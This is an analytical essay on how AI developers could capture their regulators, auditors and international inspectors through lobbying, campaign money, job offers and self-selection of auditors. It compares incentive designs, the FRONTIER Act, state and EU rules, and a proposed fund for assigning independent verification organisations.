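Anyone can do a routine task, so success is little evidence of talent and the bureaucrat gains little from extra work. A good result on a difficult task is strong evidence of talent. When results depend more on luck, both kinds of official have weaker incentives, so outsiders' difficulty in judging AI safety work is not by itself an argument for either kind.

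This result holds only if the people who judge the bureaucrat reward her for achieving her agency's goal. Professional peers and financial market participants watch central bankers. But an AI regulator who hopes to join a developer's policy team may gain more from being agreeable, in which case the same ambition will make her lenient.

In a companion paper, Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians are the better choice when vested interests have little at stake. AI companies clearly have a lot at stake. A company can legally spend money to help a politician win, but it would have to break the law to pay a bureaucrat. Insulated officials therefore have an advantage in countries where courts punish bribery, although a promised job can be a legal substitute for a bribe.

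Politicians may also delegate to protect themselves from blame. Justin Fox and Stuart Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, show that handing a decision to an expert can give a politician plausible deniability. A minister who expects a popular but risky model to cause trouble could leave the decision to a regulator she knows is lenient, then blame the regulator if something goes wrong.

### Lobbying and campaign money

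Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The headline total of $7.5 million is higher than the sum of the filings because Nvidia uses a different accounting method. The largest technology companies spend more. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter and Alphabet $5.3 million, and Alphabet paid for 111 lobbyists, according to Issue One (2026), a political reform group.

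The companies lobbied on the rules that would apply to them. OpenAI contacted Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department about cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and about safety oversight. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the lobbying has been as much about winning government support as about deterring regulation.

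These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's record quarterly lobbying spending equaled about 16 minutes of its revenue. The money pays for lobbyists, and the officials they meet get only their arguments and attention. Campaign spending is much larger and affects politicians directly. Two networks led the AI industry's spending in the 2026 midterm elections. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

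| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, which gave half of the $80 million raised by the group's main arm |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

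Leading the Future's better record means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its clearest success was in June, when it helped defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million on the race, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. A loss like this can frighten politicians who never face such a campaign themselves. Spread over the 435 seats in the House, $8 million is about $18,000 per member.

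The victory also came with setbacks. Brockman cancelled a second $25 million donation because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly. In November, Darline Graham lost a Senate race in strongly Republican South Carolina, although Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million supporting her. The total in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* includes spending by a new committee linked to the network. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an Intercept analysis which found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races.

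Candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's next governor, who then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. But the industry needs only 41 of the 100 senators on its side to block most federal bills, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

Public First outspent its rival network, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group campaigning for AI safety, told Infobae that all the money was on the side of no regulation. But much of Public First's money comes from Anthropic, a developer that new rules would cover. A politician who owed her seat to Public First might be strict with the industry in general and still hesitate to criticise Anthropic.

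### An adviser with investments

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, kept a role at his investment firm while advising President Trump on AI. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Many were indirect stakes held through funds, and the count does not measure their value.

American law bars an official from working on matters that affect his own finances, unless the government grants a waiver because it considers his interest too small to influence him. The White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. According to the cryptocurrency waiver, he and his firm had sold over $200 million of related holdings, of which at least $85 million was his. His spokeswoman said he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

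The sales reduced the conflict, but he kept some AI investments and continued to shape AI policy. There is no public evidence that these investments changed a decision, and he might have favoured light regulation anyway after a career in technology investing. The waiver procedure is the weakness because the White House decided whether its own adviser was too conflicted to advise it. Review by an ethics office that the president doesn't control would be a more credible safeguard, and so would a rule requiring an AI adviser to sell every stake in the industry.

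Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser, also drew criticism from the president's own side. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Sacks's interests were at odds with those of Trump's voters.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infobae, the companies committed to internal controls, board oversight and external audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

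The case for the Accord is that a voluntary agreement could take effect at once, while Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI. Within two months, OpenAI was citing the Accord when it announced its agreements with outside evaluators. The Accord also gives journalists and shareholders a promise to hold the companies to.

The case against the Accord is that a company can break its promise without legal penalty. External audits are also only as independent as the auditor's terms of work, and OpenAI's evaluators still depend on OpenAI for access. A president has little reason to criticise a company for breaking an agreement that he presents as his own success. Politicians could also cite the Accord as a reason not to pass a law, so it would be valuable to developers even if they complied with it fully.

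The Accord could reduce risk or mainly delay legislation, depending on how officials respond when a company breaks it. If they respond with a binding rule, the Accord will have worked as a trial period, but critics will have a strong argument that it mainly delayed legislation if officials only ask for another promise.

### Voters and an elected attorney general

Voters push politicians in the opposite direction. A Gallup poll in September 2025 found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). This majority probably includes many people who would support compulsory testing, although the question was about rules in general. In an NBC exit poll at the 2026 midterms, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

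Some politicians took this as an instruction. After the election, the Democratic senator Ed Markey promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they would need to plant new forests, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. But HR NEWS notes that AI isn't yet one of the main issues that decide how people vote. Many voters are also worried about jobs or data centres, and a politician could satisfy them by blocking a data centre without reading any safety test results.

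Elected officials can become opponents of a developer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of an "internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. The suit came about two weeks after the election, so it couldn't have won votes in it. But an attorney general who may run for office again can still benefit from taking on an unpopular industry, and he doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation to keep his job.

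Bonta had dealt with OpenAI more gently a year earlier. In October 2025 he agreed not to oppose its restructuring, in return for commitments that included greater attention to safety and a promise to stay in California. Elected officials answer for jobs and tax revenue as well as safety, so they may want both to discipline a company and to keep it in the state.

His incentives could also make him too strict. A prosecutor gains publicity on the day he files a case, but a court may take years to decide whether the accusations were fair. The court is an important check because it has to examine evidence that most voters will never see.

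### Favouring a national developer without being paid

A government can be lenient because it believes a developer's success is good for the country. It may want the tax revenue, or fear that a rival state will build more powerful AI. Delaying a model costs the developer's home country money, while people everywhere share the safety benefits. Suppose a three-month delay would cost the home country $3 billion and prevent $10 billion of expected harm worldwide, including $2 billion at home. The delay would be good for the world, but a government that considered only its own citizens would refuse it.

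National security concerns can also lead governments to restrict developers. In June 2026 the American government made Anthropic restrict access to its newest models because of cybersecurity fears, though it later lifted the restrictions. A danger that threatens the state, such as a cyberattack, is more likely to prompt such restrictions than one that mainly affects foreigners or people in the distant future.

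Buying from a developer gives a government another reason to protect it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025), OpenAI lobbyist Tony Samp describes the government as a huge potential customer and a "public validator" of new technology. Officials who have told soldiers and civil servants to rely on a model won't want to announce that it is unsafe.

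Government shareholdings in AI developers would make the conflict more direct. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and the Russian business newspaper Kommersant (2026) cites media reports that the administration has discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. If a government owned 5% of a developer worth $1.5 trillion, a safety finding that cut the company's value by 1% would cost taxpayers $750 million, which is 75 times the yearly budget of the American testing centre. No official would gain personally from softening the finding, and some might sincerely think they were protecting public money.

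Rules on gifts, waivers and job moves don't prevent this kind of leniency, because nobody has received a private benefit. Separating the ministry that promotes the AI industry from the body that tests its models would help, as would letting a body outside the country check the results.

### Should states inspect each other?

In arms control, governments check each other mainly by sending their own inspectors or by using an international body. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) contrasts this arrangement with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs about 100 inspectors of its own.

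A database at Uppsala University covers 99 verification mechanisms that states agreed between 1959 and 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches?* that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms between two states. They did so in 53% of the 38 mechanisms with more members, while 26% used a body created by the treaty and 21% used an existing outside body. International bodies ran only 21% of all 99 mechanisms but carried out 9 of the 13 verifications that followed an accusation.

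These counts show what states would accept, but not which inspectors did better work or were harder to influence. States may have chosen weak arrangements on purpose. The counts also suggest that a treaty with many members would probably need a shared inspectorate, since a hundred countries can't easily all inspect each other.

An inspector from a rival country is hard to win over, because her own government pays her and wants her to find violations. But she may exaggerate them, or use the visit to steal secrets for her country's developers. Mutual inspection also doesn't protect other countries. If the United States and China both wanted to train a dangerous model, each might overlook the other's violation, and other countries could not send inspectors of their own.

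### Who can influence an international inspector?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites, and the OPCW draw their staff and money from many countries.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the head | A board of 35 governments, with the approval of all members | All members, on the recommendation of a council of 41 governments |
| Head's term | Four years, renewable | Four years, renewable once |
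| Staff tenure | Mostly fixed-term contracts | Usually seven years at most |
| Money | Compulsory contributions from members, with the United States paying about a quarter, and voluntary gifts | Compulsory contributions from members, with the United States paying about a fifth |

An AI company would find such a body harder to capture than a national regulator, because it couldn't get the budget cut by lobbying one legislature and would have to win over many governments to change the leadership. But it could still tempt individual inspectors with jobs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW's seven-year limit already drives away experienced people. An AI inspector in her sixth year under such a limit would soon need another job, and a developer would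 be an obvious employer to approach.

A powerful government has much more influence than a company. In 2000 the OPCW's members unanimously gave its first head, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, a second term. In April 2002 they voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to dismiss him after a campaign by the United States, which accused him of mismanagement. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have complicated the case for war. In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back.

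Governments can also influence which inspectors they face. In 2023 Iran withdrew permission for several experienced IAEA inspectors, about a third of the core group working there. *Article X* of If Anyone Builds It's draft AI treaty would let both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection approve the inspectors. This would keep out obvious spies, but it would also give inspectors the same reason to be lenient that auditors in Gujarat had when factories chose them. Letting a state reject only a few names from a long list would limit the problem.

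### When the government is the violator

A national regulator can do little if her own government is breaking the rules. The officials who would normally prosecute her for hiding a violation may be the ones who ordered her to hide it, and they could punish her for reporting it. An international inspector who is paid from abroad and holds a foreign passport is much safer. The draft AI treaty would require its members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a national official may have to leave the country before she can speak.

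Inspectors can carry out a challenge inspection, an unannounced visit to a suspected site, only if a member of the chemical weapons treaty requests one, and no member ever has. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, states tend not to request one when a great power backs the violator. In 2017 Russia, Syria's patron, vetoed the renewal of a United Nations inquiry into who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The next year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let their own organisation identify the culprits, and Russia had no veto in that vote.

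Voting rules therefore affect how many governments a violator needs to block an inspection. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, so a violator would need 31 of 41 governments on its side. The draft AI treaty requires a majority to approve each inspection, so on a council of the same size, a violator would need only 21 governments to vote no or not vote.

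Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose avoiding the vote by letting unusual patterns in electricity use, chip sales or cloud computing trigger an inspection automatically. Other states would then not have to accuse a great power, but someone would still have to set the threshold, and powerful members would try to influence it. Using several kinds of evidence makes tampering harder. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the IAEA compares what states declare with what its inspectors find and with outside sources such as trade data and news reports. A government that bribed one inspector would still have to make the other evidence match the inspector's report.

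### Do independent regulators fit China?

Some treaty proposals expect each country to have an AI regulator independent of its politicians. Critics object that this can't work in China, where regulators answer to ministries under the Communist Party's leadership. A regulator there could not easily refuse an order to overlook problems in a national priority project. Local leaders add to the problem because they gain from growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries, until central inspection teams bypassed them.

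The objection is strong against a treaty that simply trusts national regulators, but weaker against one that relies on outside verification. China's nuclear safety regulator is not independent of the government either, but the country accepts IAEA inspections at some civilian sites. A treaty could require technical competence, open records and access for foreign inspectors, which a one-party state can provide without changing its constitution. The comparison has limits, because China offers those sites voluntarily and keeps its weapons programme closed, and it might regard its most advanced AI as more like the weapons than the civilian sites.

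Other countries couldn't rely on an American regulator's independence either, because the US president can now dismiss the head of almost any agency with real power over developers. Each side would therefore need evidence that the other's government couldn't alter.

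## Who checks the regulators and auditors?

An auditor may still do lenient or careless work even if a government assigns it at random, pays it well and protects its staff from dismissal, so someone else has to check it. But a developer could win over the second overseer too, and a third would have the same weakness. Proposals to solve this problem either penalize overseers for missing something or give people with different interests the power to expose what the overseers missed.

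### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, asked how a government should pay the private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, where each developer must buy oversight from a licensed company. Their mathematical model has three steps:

1. The government announces how it will pay private regulators.
2. Each regulator chooses its quality. In the main example, a high-quality regulator invests in skilled staff and good tools, which leaves it with a loss of one unit of money, and it catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. A low-quality regulator breaks even and catches nobody.
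3. Developers see which kind of regulator they face and decide whether to work safely. Cutting corners gets a product to market sooner but risks a disaster that wipes out the gain. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer makes it slow down.

The regulator matters most where society would benefit from developers working safely, but each developer would cut corners if nobody could catch them. In that situation, developers learn to work safely under a high-quality regulator and to cut corners under a low-quality one.

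The government can offer either of two payments, each worth 1.2 units. A bounty goes only to a regulator that catches an unsafe developer. What Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive goes to every regulator, but a regulator that misses an unsafe developer has to give it back. The table shows a regulator's resulting profit.

| How developers behave | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
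|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the bounty fails because a good regulator deters every developer, so it has nobody to catch and can't cover its costs. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the regulator still never collects it. Other regulators see that low-quality regulation is more profitable and copy it, so developers go back to cutting corners.

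With the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its money because there was nothing to miss, while the low-quality one has to pay it back. If c is the extra cost of good work, g is the payment and l is the low-quality regulator's chance of catching an unsafe developer, good work is more profitable when

g(1 − l²) > c.

The chance is squared because a regulator with two unsafe developers has to catch both to keep its payment. In the example, l is 0 and c is 1, so any payment above 1 is enough.

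The first row shows a remaining weakness. If developers become safe out of habit, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so regulators let their skills lapse. In Bova and colleagues' simulation of 50 regulators and 50 developers who copy their more successful peers, this cycle kept some regulators at low quality. A payment above about 2.8 would make good work profitable even if developers were always unsafe, but it would also lead regulators to slow down developers when the risk was small and society would gain from faster progress.

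Public rankings can create the same problem as a bounty. If a government ranked evaluators by how many flaws they found, and used the ranking to choose who got the next job, an evaluator whose presence kept developers careful would fall to the bottom.

### What the model leaves out

Bova and colleagues argue that a developer would find it harder to collude with many private regulators than with one public agency, but they don't model capture, and only a few teams can currently evaluate frontier models. They also expect developers to pay more to regulators that judge them favourably. In their model, though, a developer can't switch regulators after a bad report, and such switching is the main source of leniency in real audit markets.

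The model's government is also honest and discovers every danger that a regulator misses. Suppose instead that it discovers a share m of them. A low-quality regulator then keeps its payment the rest of the time, and good work is more profitable only if

mg > c.

If careful work costs an IVO an extra $5 million a year and the government discovers one missed danger in ten, the government has to put more than $50 million at stake. If it discovers half of them, the threshold falls to $10 million. Vigilant payments therefore need a public agency with its own testers, as Bova and colleagues accept. Repeat tests like Gujarat's back-checks would help by raising the share of missed dangers that the government discovers.

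If a developer offers a bribe b for silence, the condition becomes mg > c + b. If one missed danger in ten comes to light, a $20 million bribe would raise the necessary payment from $50 million to $250 million. A vigilant incentive can reward effort, but it is a weak defence against a developer willing to pay for silence.

### Rights for public-interest groups

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different check in *Tripartism* (1991), which would give a public-interest group three rights: to see all the information the regulator has, to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and to sue the company on the same terms as the regulator. A regulator that went easy on a company would have to explain itself to a group that had seen the same evidence and could sue the company itself.

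Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep some cooperation between regulators and companies. A regulator who overlooks small faults in a company that reports its own mistakes may get better results than one who punishes everything. A third-party group can accept that kind of deal and challenge one that harms the public. Because this group could also be captured, they wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its role.

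In AI, such a group could ask why an evaluator had put a worrying result in a footnote. But its members would need to read material that could help a competitor or a terrorist, and each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. A government could limit access to a few people with security clearance, but whoever grants the clearances could exclude the harshest critics. A group might also sue over every minor fault, and developers would then learn to volunteer nothing. Many groups that work on AI safety also depend on donors with stakes in AI companies, so a group's funding would need as much scrutiny as an auditor's.

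### Several overseers with separate powers

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) considers a company with two pieces of private information. A single regulator who learns both can take a bribe to conceal both. If two regulators each learn only one, neither knows what the other has found. Each has less information to conceal in exchange for a bribe, so a government can more easily afford to reward them for telling the truth.

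Separation also makes it riskier to offer a bribe. Take the earlier example, where leniency is worth $277 million to a developer and the sanction for bribery is $500 million, and suppose that each overseer has a 30% chance of reporting an offer. Before subtracting the bribe itself, a developer that approaches one overseer gains about $44 million on average. If two overseers must agree, the chance that neither reports falls to 49%, and the developer loses about $119 million on average.

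Dividing oversight between two overseers works only if they decide independently and either can stop a release. If the same president can dismiss both, or both hope to work for the same developer, the second adds much less. Separation also makes it harder for honest developers to release safe models. If each overseer wrongly blocks 10% of safe models, two with a veto will block 19%. They would also compete for the same few specialists, and each might do less because it expected the other to catch any mistake.

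### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about misconduct before overseers do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where such rewards are common, and 14% elsewhere. Other differences between the industries may explain part of the gap.

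The maximum fine for a 30-day violation of the FRONTIER Act is $30 million, so a similar reward would be $3 million to $9 million. That is two to six years of the average share award at OpenAI, so it could persuade someone to risk a career. Rewards also attract false claims, which an agency must spend time rejecting. The bill includes neither a reward nor a section protecting whistleblowers. Protection should also cover the staff of auditors and regulators, since KPMG's theft of inspection plans became known only after one of its partners spoke up.

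### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside reviewer. A compliance auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own safety plan. An IVO would judge whether the very largest developers' plans and safeguards were good enough, including for models they use only internally.

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems. In mid-September, according to Saxena, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and said that a combined package could be ready for a full House vote in December. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will lapse when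 it ends on 3 January 2027.

#### Clauses that discourage leniency

To get a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a later change compromised that independence, or if models the IVO had verified did not meet the bill's safety standard. An IVO could keep its licence if it had reported a model's problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

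This comes close to a vigilant incentive, because an IVO would lose its business for missing a danger but not for reporting one. The weakness is the safety standard, which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A lenient IVO could defend almost any approval by predicting large benefits. The Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke one of only three or four licences, especially as the Under Secretary has no protection from dismissal.

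An IVO would report at least every six months, and each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could not ask for changes to a finished report before the government saw it, though it could still pressure the IVO during drafting. The IVO would have to keep its supporting materials for five years and show them to the government on request. If those included drafts, an official could check whether the IVO had softened a finding after meeting with the developer.

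Several other clauses would make it harder to hide a problem:

- **Access.** The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff, and the IVO must report any serious limits on its access.
- **Redactions.** The developer can redact the published report, but federal and participating state officials can challenge a redaction. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and can read the original.
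- **Repeat assessments.** The Under Secretary can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.
- **Yearly review.** The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, must report on how independent IVOs are and what threatens their independence.

The repeat assessments could work like Gujarat's back-checks, but the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any, choose cases at random or use a different IVO. The GAO is better insulated from politics than the Under Secretary because the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. However, the GAO could only make recommendations, and its first report would be due a year after the bill became law. The first developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so the GAO might have few assessments to examine by then.

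#### Clauses that leave the developer in control

The developer would choose its own IVO. The bill sets no minimum term for the engagement and no limit on dismissal, so a developer could replace a strict IVO after a single report. An IVO would still be tempted to be lenient to keep a client.

Under the bill, a developer could not make a compliance auditor's pay depend on the auditor's findings, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The bill contains no such rules for IVOs, although they would make the more important judgement. Instead, the Under Secretary would have to write regulations on their conflicts of interest within 180 days. A new office with so little time and no money of its own would probably rely heavily on drafts from the industry. It could use the regulations to set longer terms or restrict dismissals, but the same developers would lobby against those measures.

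Another clause would let the Under Secretary raise, but not lower, the thresholds of revenue, spending and computing power that bring a developer or model under the rules. Raising them makes sense as computing gets cheaper and ordinary models exceed them. But the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to cover a smaller, more efficient model that turned out to be dangerous, and a developer near a threshold would always have a reason to lobby for a higher one.

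The bill would give public-interest groups none of Ayres and Braithwaite's three rights. It would exempt IVO reports held by the government from freedom-of-information requests. Members of the public could report safety incidents, but the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports.

#### Immunity from lawsuits

Nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except over deaths or serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules would not be liable. The bill also forbids IVOs from knowingly misleading in their reports, but its fines for breaking the assessment rules apply only to developers. The main penalty for an IVO would be losing its licence, though prosecutors might be able to use the general federal law against lying to the government.

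Immunity increases the incentive to be lenient. In the earlier example, an evaluator stood to lose $4 million by failing a client and $50 million in a scandal, so leniency was more profitable if the chance of exposure was below 8%. If $30 million of that $50 million were damages to victims, immunity would raise that threshold to 20%.

There is still a good argument for some protection from liability. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and no evaluator could pay for that. Without immunity, small nonprofits might refuse the work, and those that accepted it might reject safe models to protect themselves. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at several years of its fees and require it to carry insurance. A careless IVO would then lose money without facing ruin, and its insurer would have a reason to check its work.

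#### One Secretary and fewer state laws

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on that ground.

Putting one person in charge allows a quick decision and makes it clear whom to blame, but a developer then needs to influence only that person, who serves at the president's pleasure. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days of issuing an order, but would not have to explain a decision to ignore an IVO's warning. A duty to answer each warning in writing, with a copy to Congress, would make such a decision much harder to hide.

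State attorneys general could provide a second line of enforcement. Those who opted in would receive IVO reports and could sue developers for violations. But a state could not sue over a violation while a federal case about it was under way, and a federal case would suspend a state case that had already started. A federal attorney general sympathetic to the developer could therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply.

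The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Saxena reports that the office of Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic cosponsor, said this would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Developers would have one set of rules, but the country would lose overseers whom the president can't dismiss.

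### State and European rules

The table compares the rules that California, Illinois, New York and the European Union have enacted. Its entries for California and Illinois draw mainly on the survey of American laws by Kalkar and colleagues. The two California deadlines come from Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. A dash means that these sources do not cover the point.

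| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | State approves IVOs; developers need not use one | Auditors must join a state registry by 2029 | Yearly outside audit from 2028; no approving body specified | Office in the state's financial regulator; no compulsory outside audit | European AI Office; the Commission can appoint outside experts |
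| Payment | — | — | — | Charges on large developers | EU budget |
| Term | — | — | — | Head of the financial regulator serves at the governor's pleasure | No fixed term for the office's head; two renewable years for members of the expert panel |
| Conflicts of interest | IVO must show independence; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Independence standards; main registry work due by 1 December 2027 | Auditor must be "financially independent" of frontier companies | General state ethics rules | Panel experts must be independent of AI developers and publish their interests |
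| Publication | — | Transparency standards for auditors | — | Yearly report by the office | No general duty to publish a model evaluation |
| Sanctions against the overseer | — | — | — | Dismissal; general rules for officials | Staff discipline for officials |

Illinois goes further than any other state in requiring outside audits. Its requirement that auditors be financially independent should rule out an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It would do less about an auditor that owns no shares but needs next year's fee, unless regulators read the requirement broadly.

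New York and the EU avoid this problem by relying on public officials, whom a developer can't replace. In New York, the governor can dismiss the head of the financial regulator, so political pressure is the greater risk. But under the EU's rules for other kinds of AI, the makers of certain high-risk systems, such as some biometric ones, can choose which approved private body inspects them, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. National authorities can suspend or withdraw that body's approval if it fails in its duties.

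California's rules depend largely on details that its officials have yet to write. Because SB 813 is voluntary, an IVO that sets demanding conditions may have no customers.

### California's November advice

California Governor Newsom published advice on 18 November from four experts he had asked to review the state's AI safety laws. One of them was Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*. Their report recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). State officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

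According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts also want California to license IVOs and to revoke the licences of those that lack independence or technical skill. They suggest that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself, whereas the original idea of regulatory markets lets developers choose. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. METR takes no money from developers, so paying auditors from a common fund would not remove all of that pressure.

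The experts would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. This would cover many of the people who know the most about a developer's mistakes and have the least to lose by reporting them.

The experts recommend funding CalCompute, a public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, but this could work against their other recommendations. A 10% surcharge would add $500,000 to the cost of a $5 million audit and only $100,000 to that of a $1 million audit, giving developers one more reason to prefer the shallower audit. A charge based on revenue could raise the same money without that effect.

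None of this is law yet. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, but a federal law like the FRONTIER Act could block the parts that impose duties on developers.

### A fund that assigns and pays IVOs

Kalkar and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper on IVO design, describe in detail how a government could stop developers from choosing their own IVOs. One body would approve IVOs and review their work. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from companies, assign an IVO to each evaluation and pay the IVO. Neither companies nor IVOs would help govern the fund.

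An evaluation would go through these steps:

1. Interested IVOs submit a plan that sets out their methods, the evidence they need and their costs.
2. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects inadequate plans, then chooses by rotation or competition. Price can't be the only criterion.
3. The company can object to the chosen IVO only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
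4. The fund pays as the IVO completes agreed stages of the work. The IVO earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.
5. The approving body reviews a sample of evaluations, including some chosen at random, some with especially serious consequences and some that drew credible complaints.

An IVO with serious or repeated faults would receive no new work and could lose its approval, while good reviews would help it win later assignments. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original IVO could veto. IVOs could not sell advice to companies they evaluate.

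This design deals with repeat business more thoroughly than the FRONTIER Act does. It also avoids the bounty problem by banning rewards for finding more failures, and it gives IVOs a reason to invest in better methods by linking future work to good reviews. But the reviewers would still have to discover what an IVO had missed. If they only read its files, m would stay low. They would find more by repeating the tests, but that would cost more.

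The fund would also need protection from the companies that pay into it. Kalkar and colleagues want an outside public body to approve its budget and fees, and an independent auditor to check its accounts every year. They cite the FDA's user fees as a model for making companies pay. Those fees also gave drug companies a say in review deadlines every five years, so a government should make the AI fee permanent and keep review times out of any negotiation over it.

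The plan's greatest difficulty is the number of institutions it requires. Besides the approving body and the fund, it needs organisations to certify evaluators, write standards, validate test methods and settle disputes, and many of these don't yet exist. If only a few hundred people have the skills to staff them, the same colleagues may end up doing the evaluations, reviewing them and hearing the appeals. Kalkar and colleagues suggest introducing the requirements in stages. They work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from a large compulsory fund, but their proposal would also subject evaluators to much more scrutiny than they face now.

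The reviews are modelled partly on those of the American audit board whose inspection plans were leaked to KPMG, so they would need protection against similar leaks.
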